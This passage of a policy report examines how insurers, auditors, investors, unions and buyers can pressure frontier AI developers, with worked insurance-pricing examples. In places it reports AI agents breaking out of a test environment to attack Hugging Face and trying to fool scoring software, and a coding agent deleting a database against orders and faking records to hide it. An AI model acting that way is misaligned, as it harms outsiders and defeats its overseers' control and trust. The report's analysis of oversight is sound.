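# How insurers, auditors, investors, standards bodies, professions, unions and buyers can limit the risks of transformative AI

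## What private actors can do to an AI developer, and how to tell whether it works

Private governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of commercial, professional and workplace power, rather than law, to change how companies build and test AI systems. For example, an insurer can refuse a policy, an auditor can decline to sign, and a customer can buy elsewhere. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four such mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement (the rules by which organisations choose what to buy) and the due diligence that investors do before committing money. Standards bodies, professions and organised workers have comparable power. A private lever is anything a non-state actor can grant or withhold that changes what a developer finds worth doing.

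Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so a system that automated most research or most office work could qualify whether or not it resembled a human mind. Nobody has a conclusive test for when a system becomes transformative, so insurers, investors and other private actors have to deal with companies trying to build such systems before anyone can confirm that they have succeeded.

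A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are current examples. A firm that builds a product on another company's model is not a frontier developer, though its insurer may worry about the same model. Frontier developers also run models they have not released, including some they never will, so their products are an incomplete guide to what they do.

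A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm too large for anyone to repair or compensate for, such as thousands of deaths or the failure of power, payment or hospital systems across a country. People might cause such harm by using a capable model as a weapon, or a model might cause it by acting against its developer's instructions.

Most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. A shareholder can sell and a customer can cancel, but a patient in a hospital whose computers fail may have no dealings with the developer at all. Economists call a cost of this sort an externality: it falls on somebody outside the bargain, so the price leaves it out. Tomei and colleagues write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

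RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Harm to strangers enters the formula only if somebody makes the investor pay for it.

Suppose a training run should earn a developer $500 million and carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the profit, but a developer that bears none of it will go ahead. Suppose also that closer monitoring would remove most of the danger for $50 million. The developer still gains nothing by paying for it. But if a large customer will cancel a contract that earns the developer $80 million unless the monitoring is in place, the developer loses less by paying. The threat works because the contract earns more than the monitoring costs, even though it earns far less than the expected damage. An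 $80 million threat would not persuade the developer to abandon the run, because that would mean giving up $500 million.

### Seven actors

| Actor | What it can withhold | Why a developer may want it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers | Cover | Protection against large claims |
| Auditors | An opinion that the company's claims hold up | Credibility with outsiders |
| Investors | Capital and votes | Money for computing power; control of the board |
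| Standards bodies | A certificate | Proof of good practice for customers and courts |
| Professions | Professional standing | Staff whose judgement others trust |
| Workers and unions | Labour | Scarce research and engineering skill |
| Buyers | Custom | Revenue |

Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, supports several of these measures. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to buy insurance and to seek an audit or certificate that it can show a court as evidence of reasonable care. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that without liability rules, insurers cannot price AI risk and private overseers' findings have no consequences.

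### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. An internal prototype was behind most of the activity. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that it had never intended to release this model.

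In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know what the board meant, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July and involved about 700 agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

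OpenAI first said the agents were looking for test answers, but two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

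The harm fell on outsiders, though it was not catastrophic. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents in this and other incidents, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI,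 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Of the seven actors, employees could have known the most beforehand by far, since a few of them watched the warning signs in May. An auditor with access to internal records could have found the same signs. More importantly, the auditor could have found that OpenAI had software to monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An insurer could have learned of the gap by adding a question to its application form about whether the monitoring covers internal testing. A large investor could have asked the same question, as could a buyer large enough to insist on an answer.

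Ordinary buyers had almost no chance of detecting the problem, because they saw only the version with strong safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. A standards body that certified only released products could easily have passed the company because of precautions that were missing where the break-in began. A professional body would probably have learned of the problem only if a member had reported it.

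Afterwards, each actor could withhold something, but doing so would not always hurt the developer. An insurer could decline to renew, or make cover conditional on monitoring internal tests. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, reported in August that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, while the industry was unsure whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker. Companies of every kind buy those policies, so new wording may change what a victim can claim before it costs a developer any money. An auditor could refuse a clean opinion and a standards body could suspend a certificate, but only if OpenAI had wanted the opinion or certificate. Investors could vote against directors or hold back new money.

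Buyers could leave OpenAI, but it was not obvious where they should go, because Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies. Hugging Face itself drew closer to OpenAI and joined a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work. AI researchers need no licence to practise, so a professional body can take away little beyond membership and reputation. Employees could refuse to work on the next model, though they may have had some effect without going that far. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that on 28 September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that its researchers had voiced. It is unclear whether managers would have listened if the researchers had been easy to replace.

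### Constraint and legitimation

A constraint is a costly change in a company's conduct that would not have happened without the lever. The change must be costly because a company may make a free one simply to please. Whether the lever caused the change matters even more and is much harder to establish. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) was still on hold. OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant. It attributed the pause to the break-in and the growing abilities of its models, and did not credit any insurer, investor or customer. By that account, the pause was a costly change in conduct, but no private lever caused it.

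Legitimation occurs when a company gains trust, or faces less demand for law, without a matching change in its conduct. Tomei and colleagues expect insurance to make "safety-washing", in which companies appear safer than they are, less attractive. Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules while providing only the appearance of accountability. Both could be right about the same intervention. A certificate, for example, might force a company to fix a minor problem while reassuring the public about a major one it hasn't fixed.

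Five questions help to tell the two apart.

1. Can the actor see what the company does, including with unreleased models? The break-in began with a prototype that no customer could buy, and public disclosure is a poor substitute for access. According to Bonta's complaint, as Xinhua reported it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 public. Legal force does not guarantee a better view. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, as Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported. An insurer has no subpoena, but it can make access a condition of cover, and with a company that badly wants cover this may get further.

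2. Can the actor withhold something the company needs? The loss has to exceed the cost of the safer conduct. A certificate that no customer, court or lender asks for gives its issuer no hold over anyone. Needs also change: a developer short of cash has to listen to investors in a way that a profitable one does not.

3. Who chooses and pays the actor? A company that picks its own inspector can pick a lenient one, or an honest one with a narrow brief. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and, as Forlini noted, asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs in May fell outside those dates.

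4. Can the company go elsewhere? If one insurer asks hard questions about internal testing and nine do not, the strict one may simply lose the business. Going elsewhere includes doing without, as when a rich developer decides to bear its own losses.

5. Did conduct change compared with similar companies not subject to the lever? A comparison of one company before and after is weak evidence, because an accident can frighten a whole industry at once. An insurer that began to demand monitoring in August 2026 might see every client improve by December and still have caused none of it.

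Questions 1 to 4 concern the actor's power and independence. An actor can do well on all four and still change nothing, as an invented case shows. Northmoor, a frontier developer, earns a third of its revenue from hospitals. The hospitals jointly choose and pay an inspector, and Northmoor gives the inspector full access to its unreleased models. Every hospital in the market has agreed to cancel if the inspector objects, and Northmoor has no other buyers to replace them. The inspector demands monitoring of internal tests, and within a year the share monitored rises from 40 to 95 per cent. The inspector then publishes a favourable report.

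Over the same year, the share at a rival that sells nothing to hospitals rises from 42 to 96 per cent. Both companies were reacting to the same accident. Northmoor's share rises by 55 percentage points and the rival's by 54, so on this comparison the inspector accounts for only one point. Yet patients come to trust Northmoor more than its rival, and a legislator who had drafted a bill on monitoring cites the report and drops the bill. These effects are legitimation, even though nobody lied and the inspector did the job well.

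The comparison can also understate the inspector's influence. If the rival acted because it wanted to sell to hospitals one day, the inspector influenced both companies, and the subtraction hides that. There are also so few frontier developers that one unusual year at one of them can distort the result. A budget that Northmoor approved before the inspector arrived would be better evidence, because it would show what the company planned to do anyway. So would a costly precaution that the inspector demanded and that the accident gave nobody else a reason to adopt.

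## How an insurer prices, conditions or refuses AI risk

A company with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the compensation the company owes to people it has harmed, up to an agreed limit. An insurer loses money when its client causes an accident, so it has a reason to make the client more careful. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that the client has less reason to be careful once someone else bears the loss. Whether insurance makes an AI company safer depends on which effect is larger.

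An underwriter decides whether to sell a policy, at what price and on what terms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one would do this for AI agents. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that stands to profit if insurers decide that AI agents can be underwritten. Most of the paper is about companies that use frontier developers' models or build products on them. There are thousands of these companies, so an insurer can spread its losses across them, which it can't do with a handful of frontier developers.

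### From application to claim

Trout and colleagues would have the underwriter begin by asking whether the AI agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. The underwriter would also ask who is responsible for AI risk and whether that person can explain basic safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: handle untrusted input, read private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. An agent that could do all three might read a malicious web page and follow its hidden instructions to send out customer records.

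These questions are easy to ask, but many insurers don't yet ask them. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked better clients than average, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. Applicants also often fill in questionnaires wrongly, some by mistake and some on purpose.

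An underwriter who doesn't trust the form can have somebody test the agent. A performance evaluation measures how often the agent fails at its ordinary work. In red teaming, testers attack it to find out how badly it can fail. In chaos testing, they break one part of a system, such as one agent in a team, to see whether the other parts contain the fault or spread it.

AIUC estimates that reported incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025, as incidents doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But the worst incidents have become more serious. In 2022 a chatbot at Air Canada invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies for wrongful death.

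It is much less clear how well test scores predict claims. A test of one agent reveals little about how thousands of agents will interact. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study that problem full time. An agent might also try to fool the scoring software, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. If it succeeded in an insurer's test, its owner could get a lower premium even though the agent was no safer.

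For the price, Trout and colleagues propose a formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance that a task causes one, and exposure is the number of tasks. The system factor is lower for an agent with good safeguards, and the sector factor is higher in fields such as finance. The last factor is a charge for accumulation risk, the risk that one failure causes claims under many policies at once.

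Calder, an invented company, uses AI agents to answer questions from pension savers. The agents handle 120,000 tasks a year, one task in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000, so the expected annual loss is $60,000. Multiplying this by a system factor of 1, a sector factor of 1.25 and an accumulation factor of 1.2 gives $90,000, and a 10 per cent profit margin brings the premium to $100,000. For a policy with a $10 million limit, that is 1 per cent of the limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 3 per cent for the professional liability policies that technology companies buy.

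Each number in Calder's calculation is hard to find. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a client's revenue or size, which are poor measures of how much it uses AI. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the underwriter. The length of task that coding agents can complete doubles about every four months, and at that rate the agents on sale after a year can complete tasks eight times as long as the agents behind the claims could. The accumulation factor is the most uncertain, because three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

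Insurers can price a risk even when they have little data. Early nuclear insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found this was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout concludes from several such cases that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure, but badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

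Next the underwriter sets terms. It can refuse to sell the policy unless the client has a particular safeguard, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from the policy. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that begin with a fault in the underlying model, because no single client can prevent them and they could hit thousands of clients together.

Such a clause is hard to apply. If Calder's agent gives a saver a false figure, the model may have invented it, or Calder may have supplied an outdated document. To find out, the insurer might have to put the same question to the model without Calder's software and check which documents the agent had retrieved. It can do neither without good records. If 200 savers received the same false figure, the parties could also argue over whether Calder had one claim or 200. Insurers had a similar dispute over the World Trade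 Center, where billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were one event or two.

The exclusion may have little effect on the model's developer. If Calder's insurer refuses to cover losses caused by the model's faults, Calder pays for them unless it can recover the money from the developer. Many contracts would have to change before the exclusion cost a frontier developer anything.

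A client may replace its model a week after the insurer tests it, so the insurer has to keep checking after the policy begins. Trout and colleagues suggest quarterly tests and a yearly audit, with time for the client to fix problems before the insurer raises the price or declines to renew. This takes a lot of labour, and they expect insurers eventually to get much of the information from cloud companies and frontier developers, which can see whether a customer has its content filters switched on and what its agents do. Insurers would then depend on frontier developers for information about other companies. They would learn nothing this way about the developers' own unreleased models, and the Hugging Face break-in began with one of those.

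When an AI agent causes harm, the insurer has to help contain the damage, find out what went wrong and decide whether to pay. Cyber insurers keep lawyers and forensic firms on call for this work, but few firms can yet diagnose a misbehaving agent while it is still running. Investigators can reconstruct much of an incident from records of the agent's instructions and actions. However, a web page that misled the agent may have changed since, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are too immature to establish why the agent acted as it did.

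Insurers' claims records can help make a field safer. From the 1980s, American malpractice insurers opened their files to the anaesthetists' professional society, which used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers regard the project as a major reason. AI insurers have no comparable pool of claims, and each has a commercial motive to keep its data private.

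### What a discount can buy

Suppose Calder's insurer offers a 20 per cent discount for a safeguard that costs $500,000 a year. The system factor falls from 1 to 0.8, which cuts the annual premium from $100,000 to $80,000, so Calder would spend $500,000 a year to save $20,000. Even if the premium fell to zero, Calder would recover only a fifth of the cost. If the safeguard were a one-time purchase at the same price, the discount would take 25 years to cover it.

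Even under more generous assumptions, the discount would not pay for the safeguard. If the premium were 3 per cent of the limit, the top of the usual range, Calder would pay $300,000 and the discount would save it $60,000. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by as much as 40 per cent according to their engineers' findings, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 per cent. Neither percentage would come close to covering the cost of this safeguard, though a discount could still persuade a company to adopt a cheap one.

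Price matters more when the policy is very large. Insurers told Trout that up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At 6 per cent, a $200 million policy would cost $12 million, and a 20 per cent discount would save $2.4 million, nearly five times the cost of Calder's safeguard. But today's AI policies have limits of only up to about $50 million.

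Refusing to insure a developer can put more pressure on it than offering a discount. Say Calder earns $3 million a year from banks that will deal only with insured suppliers. If the insurer will not sell it a policy without the safeguard, Calder stands to lose that $3 million rather than a $20,000 discount, so it buys the safeguard. Trout reports that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for AI developers selling to large businesses, so a refusal could lose them sales.

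An insurer's refusal would not hurt Calder if another insurer sold it the same policy without requiring the safeguard. The banks would also have to check what the policy covers, because a bank that asks only for proof of general liability insurance may accept a policy that excludes AI. Calder could then satisfy its customers without changing anything.

### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

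Trout models when insurance reduces harm, starting with an ideal company that understands its risks, reasons well and pays for all the damage it does. Such a company would take the right amount of care without an insurer. Real companies fall short because of what Trout calls distortions. A company may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause and so has no reason to worry about the part it can't pay for. It may be racing rivals for market share, or leave safety research to others because everybody benefits from the results. Its founders may be overconfident.

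Insurance adds moral hazard to these distortions, but the insurer's safety demands reduce harm. When those demands prevent more harm than the moral hazard adds, the difference is the net regulatory effect. Suppose an uninsured company causes $10 million of expected harm a year, and being insured makes it less careful, which raises the figure to $12 million. If the insurer's demands prevent $5 million of harm, the total falls to $7 million, a net regulatory effect of $3 million. If they prevent only $1 million, the total is $11 million, and the public would have been better off had the company stayed uninsured.

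Scholars agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but disagree about how often. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are among the optimists. Their *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which Trout summarises, compares insurers to regulators, because both have to estimate harm and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money by preventing accidents. Safer clients also let it charge less and win more customers.

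Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). If one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can win that client with a lower price and benefit from the reduced risk. Insurers competing for business may also underprice the risk. And a liability insurer can reduce claims without reducing harm, by helping clients comply on paper or hide evidence. They accept, though, that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses.

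The evidence Trout collects supports parts of both positions. In one American study, drivers who let their car insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with, and became 30 per cent safer once they were monitored. The second finding matters more, because an insurer doesn't prevent accidents merely by attracting careful drivers. In studies of pollution, cover for small, frequent releases sometimes increased harm, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced it.

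Trout thinks insurers could do the most to reduce AI risk by covering rare catastrophes that harm third parties. Customers already punish developers for faulty products, so insurers have less to correct in those cases. But insurers are building their AI business around hallucinations, data leaks and similar failures, and ordinary policies exclude radiological harm, war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore wants a law requiring frontier developers to buy cover for named catastrophes, some of which could cost more than the insurance market can pay.

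The model also assumes that the company is liable for the harm it causes. Commenters writing for the Institute for Law & AI shared Hadfield and Freedman's view that insurance depends on liability. They objected that the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) expected insurance to work alone. Trout adds that the kind of liability matters. If a victim has to prove negligence, the insurer can save money by improving the client's legal defence. If the company must pay whether or not it was careless, preventing the accident becomes the better investment.

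### The market in 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is silent coverage, which exists only because an older policy does not mention AI. According to Trout and colleagues, silent coverage made up over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the client's favour, so a company may have AI cover that it never asked for, with no extra charge or safety conditions to offset the moral hazard.

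Insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, issued forms that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such forms by July. Approval only permits an insurer to use a form, so this figure doesn't measure how many policies now contain an exclusion.

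A smaller group of insurers sells cover that names AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were specialising. Munich Re concentrates on models that become less accurate over time, Armilla on hallucinations and wider AI liability, and Coalition on deepfake fraud. The researchers counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public material named it, so they treat their results as an upper bound on the cover available. These products are also expensive, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

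AI agents that disobey instructions are especially awkward for insurers. In 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. Policies normally exclude harm that the client intends, but nobody at Replit intended this. The incident partly resembles a software error and partly the act of a dishonest employee, and older policies do not settle which comparison applies. Leung and colleagues identify a similar doubt about agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions, because a cyber policy may cover only unauthorised access to a computer and the agent's access was authorised. The insurers that began reviewing their cyber policies after the Hugging Face break-in face the same kind of question.

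An exclusion makes the company responsible for its own losses again. This should encourage more care than silent coverage does, because it removes the moral hazard, but only if the company notices the clause, has enough money to lose and believes the danger is real. A start-up that could never pay a $100 million judgment is in much the same position with or without the exclusion. The new forms also mainly affect companies with little control over how a model behaves, because most businesses that buy general liability insurance use AI rather than develop it.

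An exclusion can stop an activity when someone else requires insurance for it. After the attacks of 11 September, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Loan contracts already required that cover, so airlines grounded aircraft and developers halted building projects until governments stepped in. The exclusions had this effect only because of the loan terms, and they did not make any of the projects safer.

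There is no comparable record for AI. In one survey, about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects, but they gave possible errors as the reason, not a lack of insurance. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover that exclusions remove. If they do, an underwriter will ask them about AI, perhaps for the first time. Any restraint would then come from the new policy's conditions. A company that doesn't buy such a policy may carry on as before, with nobody to compensate its victims if it fails.

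### The cyber precedent

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, because it also covers a fast-changing technology for which data is poor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a hopeful account of the 2010s, when insurers became nervous about attacks they could not assess and multi-factor authentication (asking users for a second proof of identity) became standard.

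Daniel Schwarcz, the sceptic mentioned above, and Josephine Wolff draw the opposite lesson in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They wrote it shortly after California passed a law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and does not focus on liability. According to Trout, they argue more broadly that cyber insurers have struggled to price an individual company's security. These insurers rely on things that are easy to check, such as the company's size and sector, so a company that improves its security may see little change in its premium.

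Their more troubling objection is that insurance can keep companies from learning from attacks on others. After an attack, the insurer sends in lawyers, who hire the forensic investigators. A frank report on what went wrong could help other companies, but it could also help a victim prove negligence, so the lawyers have reason to keep it quiet. If they do, the insurer pays out less on this claim while its other clients remain open to the same attack.

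Trout replies that insurers don't need an exact price to change behaviour, since they can refuse to cover a company that lacks multi-factor authentication. Even a crude price may discourage the riskiest expansion. If Calder's insurer charged by use, the $100,000 premium would come to about 83 cents a task, and Calder might drop tasks that earned less than that. This would reduce risky activity but wouldn't make the remaining tasks safer.

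Trout and colleagues also point out that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers consistently have loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) more than 20 per cent below the market's. When ransomware attacks surged, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. In a survey of German businesses, losses among insured companies rose by about 70 per cent over four years, compared with 250 per cent across the economy.

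These figures are weaker evidence of safer conduct than they look. An insurer can lower its loss ratio by charging more or by turning away risky companies, which can still be attacked. Trout and colleagues argue that pricing alone cannot explain such large differences, but they count careful selection of clients among the other causes. The German comparison has a similar weakness, because companies that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful before they bought it. Stronger evidence would come from following similar companies before and after only some of them had to meet an insurer's demands.

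Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier, and softened the ransomware surge, if competition for customers had not weakened their demands. Insurers gained more power to require it after losses had pushed up premiums. By then, companies had also seen the attacks and had their own reasons to adopt it.

Trout and colleagues note that insurers should find it easier to share data on how often a model hallucinates than details of a security breach, because the data are less useful to criminals. But they concede that developers are unlikely to voluntarily report near misses that would damage their reputation, and that governments will probably have to require some disclosure.

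### The asbestos precedent

Asbestos is a harder case for the optimists, because some insurers recognised the danger early. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported in a US government bulletin that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because they thought the work was bad for health. The industry still kept growing, and American use of asbestos did not peak until the 1970s.

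Refusing to cover the workers protected the life insurers from early deaths but did not reduce the dust. A worker could still do the job without life insurance, and the manufacturer needed no life insurer's approval to run a factory. The refusal was public, in a bulletin anyone could read.

Liability insurers had more power over the manufacturers, but the delay between exposure and illness weakened their reasons to use it. People who breathed the dust in the 1950s and 1960s filed mass lawsuits decades later. Many policies covered any harm that began while they were in force, however late the claim arrived. Trout explains that by the time a claim arrived, the insurer could hardly use a higher premium to correct what a factory had done 30 years before, and the manufacturer might no longer exist. An underwriter could also take credit for selling cheap policies and leave the losses to a successor.

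Trout cites the discovery that asbestos was harmful as an example of new science that insurers struggle to predict. But Hoffman's bulletin suggests that ignorance was only part of the explanation, because one branch of the insurance business was acting on the danger long before another had to pay for it.

AI agents usually cause harm faster than asbestos does. Trout and colleagues expect frequent software updates to shorten the delay before a hidden fault produces claims, which would give insurers a better chance to respond. But when an insurer excludes AI from a hospital's policy, the hospital loses that cover and the developer can still sell the same model. Asbestos manufacturers likewise kept hiring workers whom no life insurer would cover.

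## Insuring losses too large for the insurance market

Insurers can pay for accidents because only a few clients have one in any year, and everyone's premiums cover the cost. At a frontier AI developer, a single fault could cause a catastrophe that triggers thousands of claims at once, and the total could exceed what the market will cover for any one company. Insurers would also have no record of similar losses to use in setting premiums, and the developer could not pay for all the harm itself.

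### Who bears a $500 billion loss

Ferrin, an invented frontier developer, has $30 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. For simplicity, it causes either that loss or none. Society's expected loss is $500 million a year. Ferrin can't lose more than the $30 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is $30 million a year, or 6 per cent of society's, and it is judgment-proof for the rest. A safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would be worth $250 million a year to society but only $15 million to Ferrin, so Ferrin would not pay $20 million a year for it.

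Suppose Ferrin wants $2 billion of cover. Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. If insurers did sell the policy at the rate they quoted for smaller ones, 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, Ferrin would pay $120 million to $200 million a year.

| Who pays | Share of the $500 billion | Expected cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ferrin | $30 billion (6%) | $30 million |
| The insurer | $2 billion (0.4%) | $2 million |
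| Victims and taxpayers | $468 billion (93.6%) | $468 million |

The policy doesn't make Ferrin more careless about this loss, because Ferrin would still lose everything it owns. But it could make Ferrin more careless about a $1 billion accident, which the insurer would pay for in full.

Insurers charge heavily for dangers they can't estimate, so the premium is 60 to 100 times the insurer's expected payout. If the insurer varied its price by 40 per cent, as nuclear insurers have done, Ferrin could save $48 million to $80 million a year, more than its entire stake in the danger. But the insurer can't sensibly grant that discount without finding out how safe Ferrin is. Most of any safety gain has to come from the insurer's inspections and policy conditions, and very little from the $2 billion the insurer puts at risk.

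Some evidence suggests that judgment-proof companies behave worse. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found a strong effect, including Judson Boomhower's work on drilling, which also found that compulsory insurance can help. Economists have also identified an opposite effect, in which a company near bankruptcy may overspend on safety because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This effect weakens as accidents become less likely, so it provides little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

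Trout nonetheless concludes that AI developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause is not the main reason they take too little care. Trout considers whether each company could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups probably couldn't. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. On this view, the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence matter more.

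That is an intuition about two people, and the $20 billion test supports it, because a company could pass and still be unable to pay $500 billion. But a larger policy would do little to close that gap, since even at the $20 billion ceiling an insurer would bear only 4 per cent of Ferrin's loss.

### Why insurers cannot spread the risk

Insurers often judge a new risk against nine criteria known as the Berliner framework. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, generative AI fails three of them outright: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and clients know far more about their own risks than insurers do. CSIS considers the third failure the most fundamental because the others become easier to fix once an insurer can see what AI a client is running.

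Better information about each client would not remove accumulation risk, the risk that many clients claim at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with limits of $10 million, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, totalling $100 million. If the claims are independent, they will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and the only risk is a 1 per cent annual chance of a fault that affects them all, the expected cost is still $100 million. A year with the fault would bring $10 billion in claims, and an insurer that had set aside $200 million would be insolvent.

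Three developers supply most deployed models, so a fault in one model can cause losses for many insured businesses at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because the model had begun to reinforce users' delusions. Trout and colleagues list other ways for losses to arrive together. Three companies provide about 60 per cent of cloud computing, a single appeal court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable at once, and agents from different companies could set off one another's failures, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

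Companies that build on these models have some protection, because most keep a backup from another developer and developers patch faults quickly. A backup helps if a model goes offline, but it helps less if the model gives bad answers for a month before anybody notices. For now, insurers mostly rely on exclusions and low limits.

The amount of commercial insurance a company can buy depends on how much insurers will risk on one client. Trout finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and that no company seems able to combine several into more than about $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion. Ferrin's accident would use up nearly half of that surplus, which also has to cover hurricanes and all other insured losses.

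AI developers' actual insurance cover is far below the ceiling. CSIS reports that OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds.

### How the United States insured nuclear power

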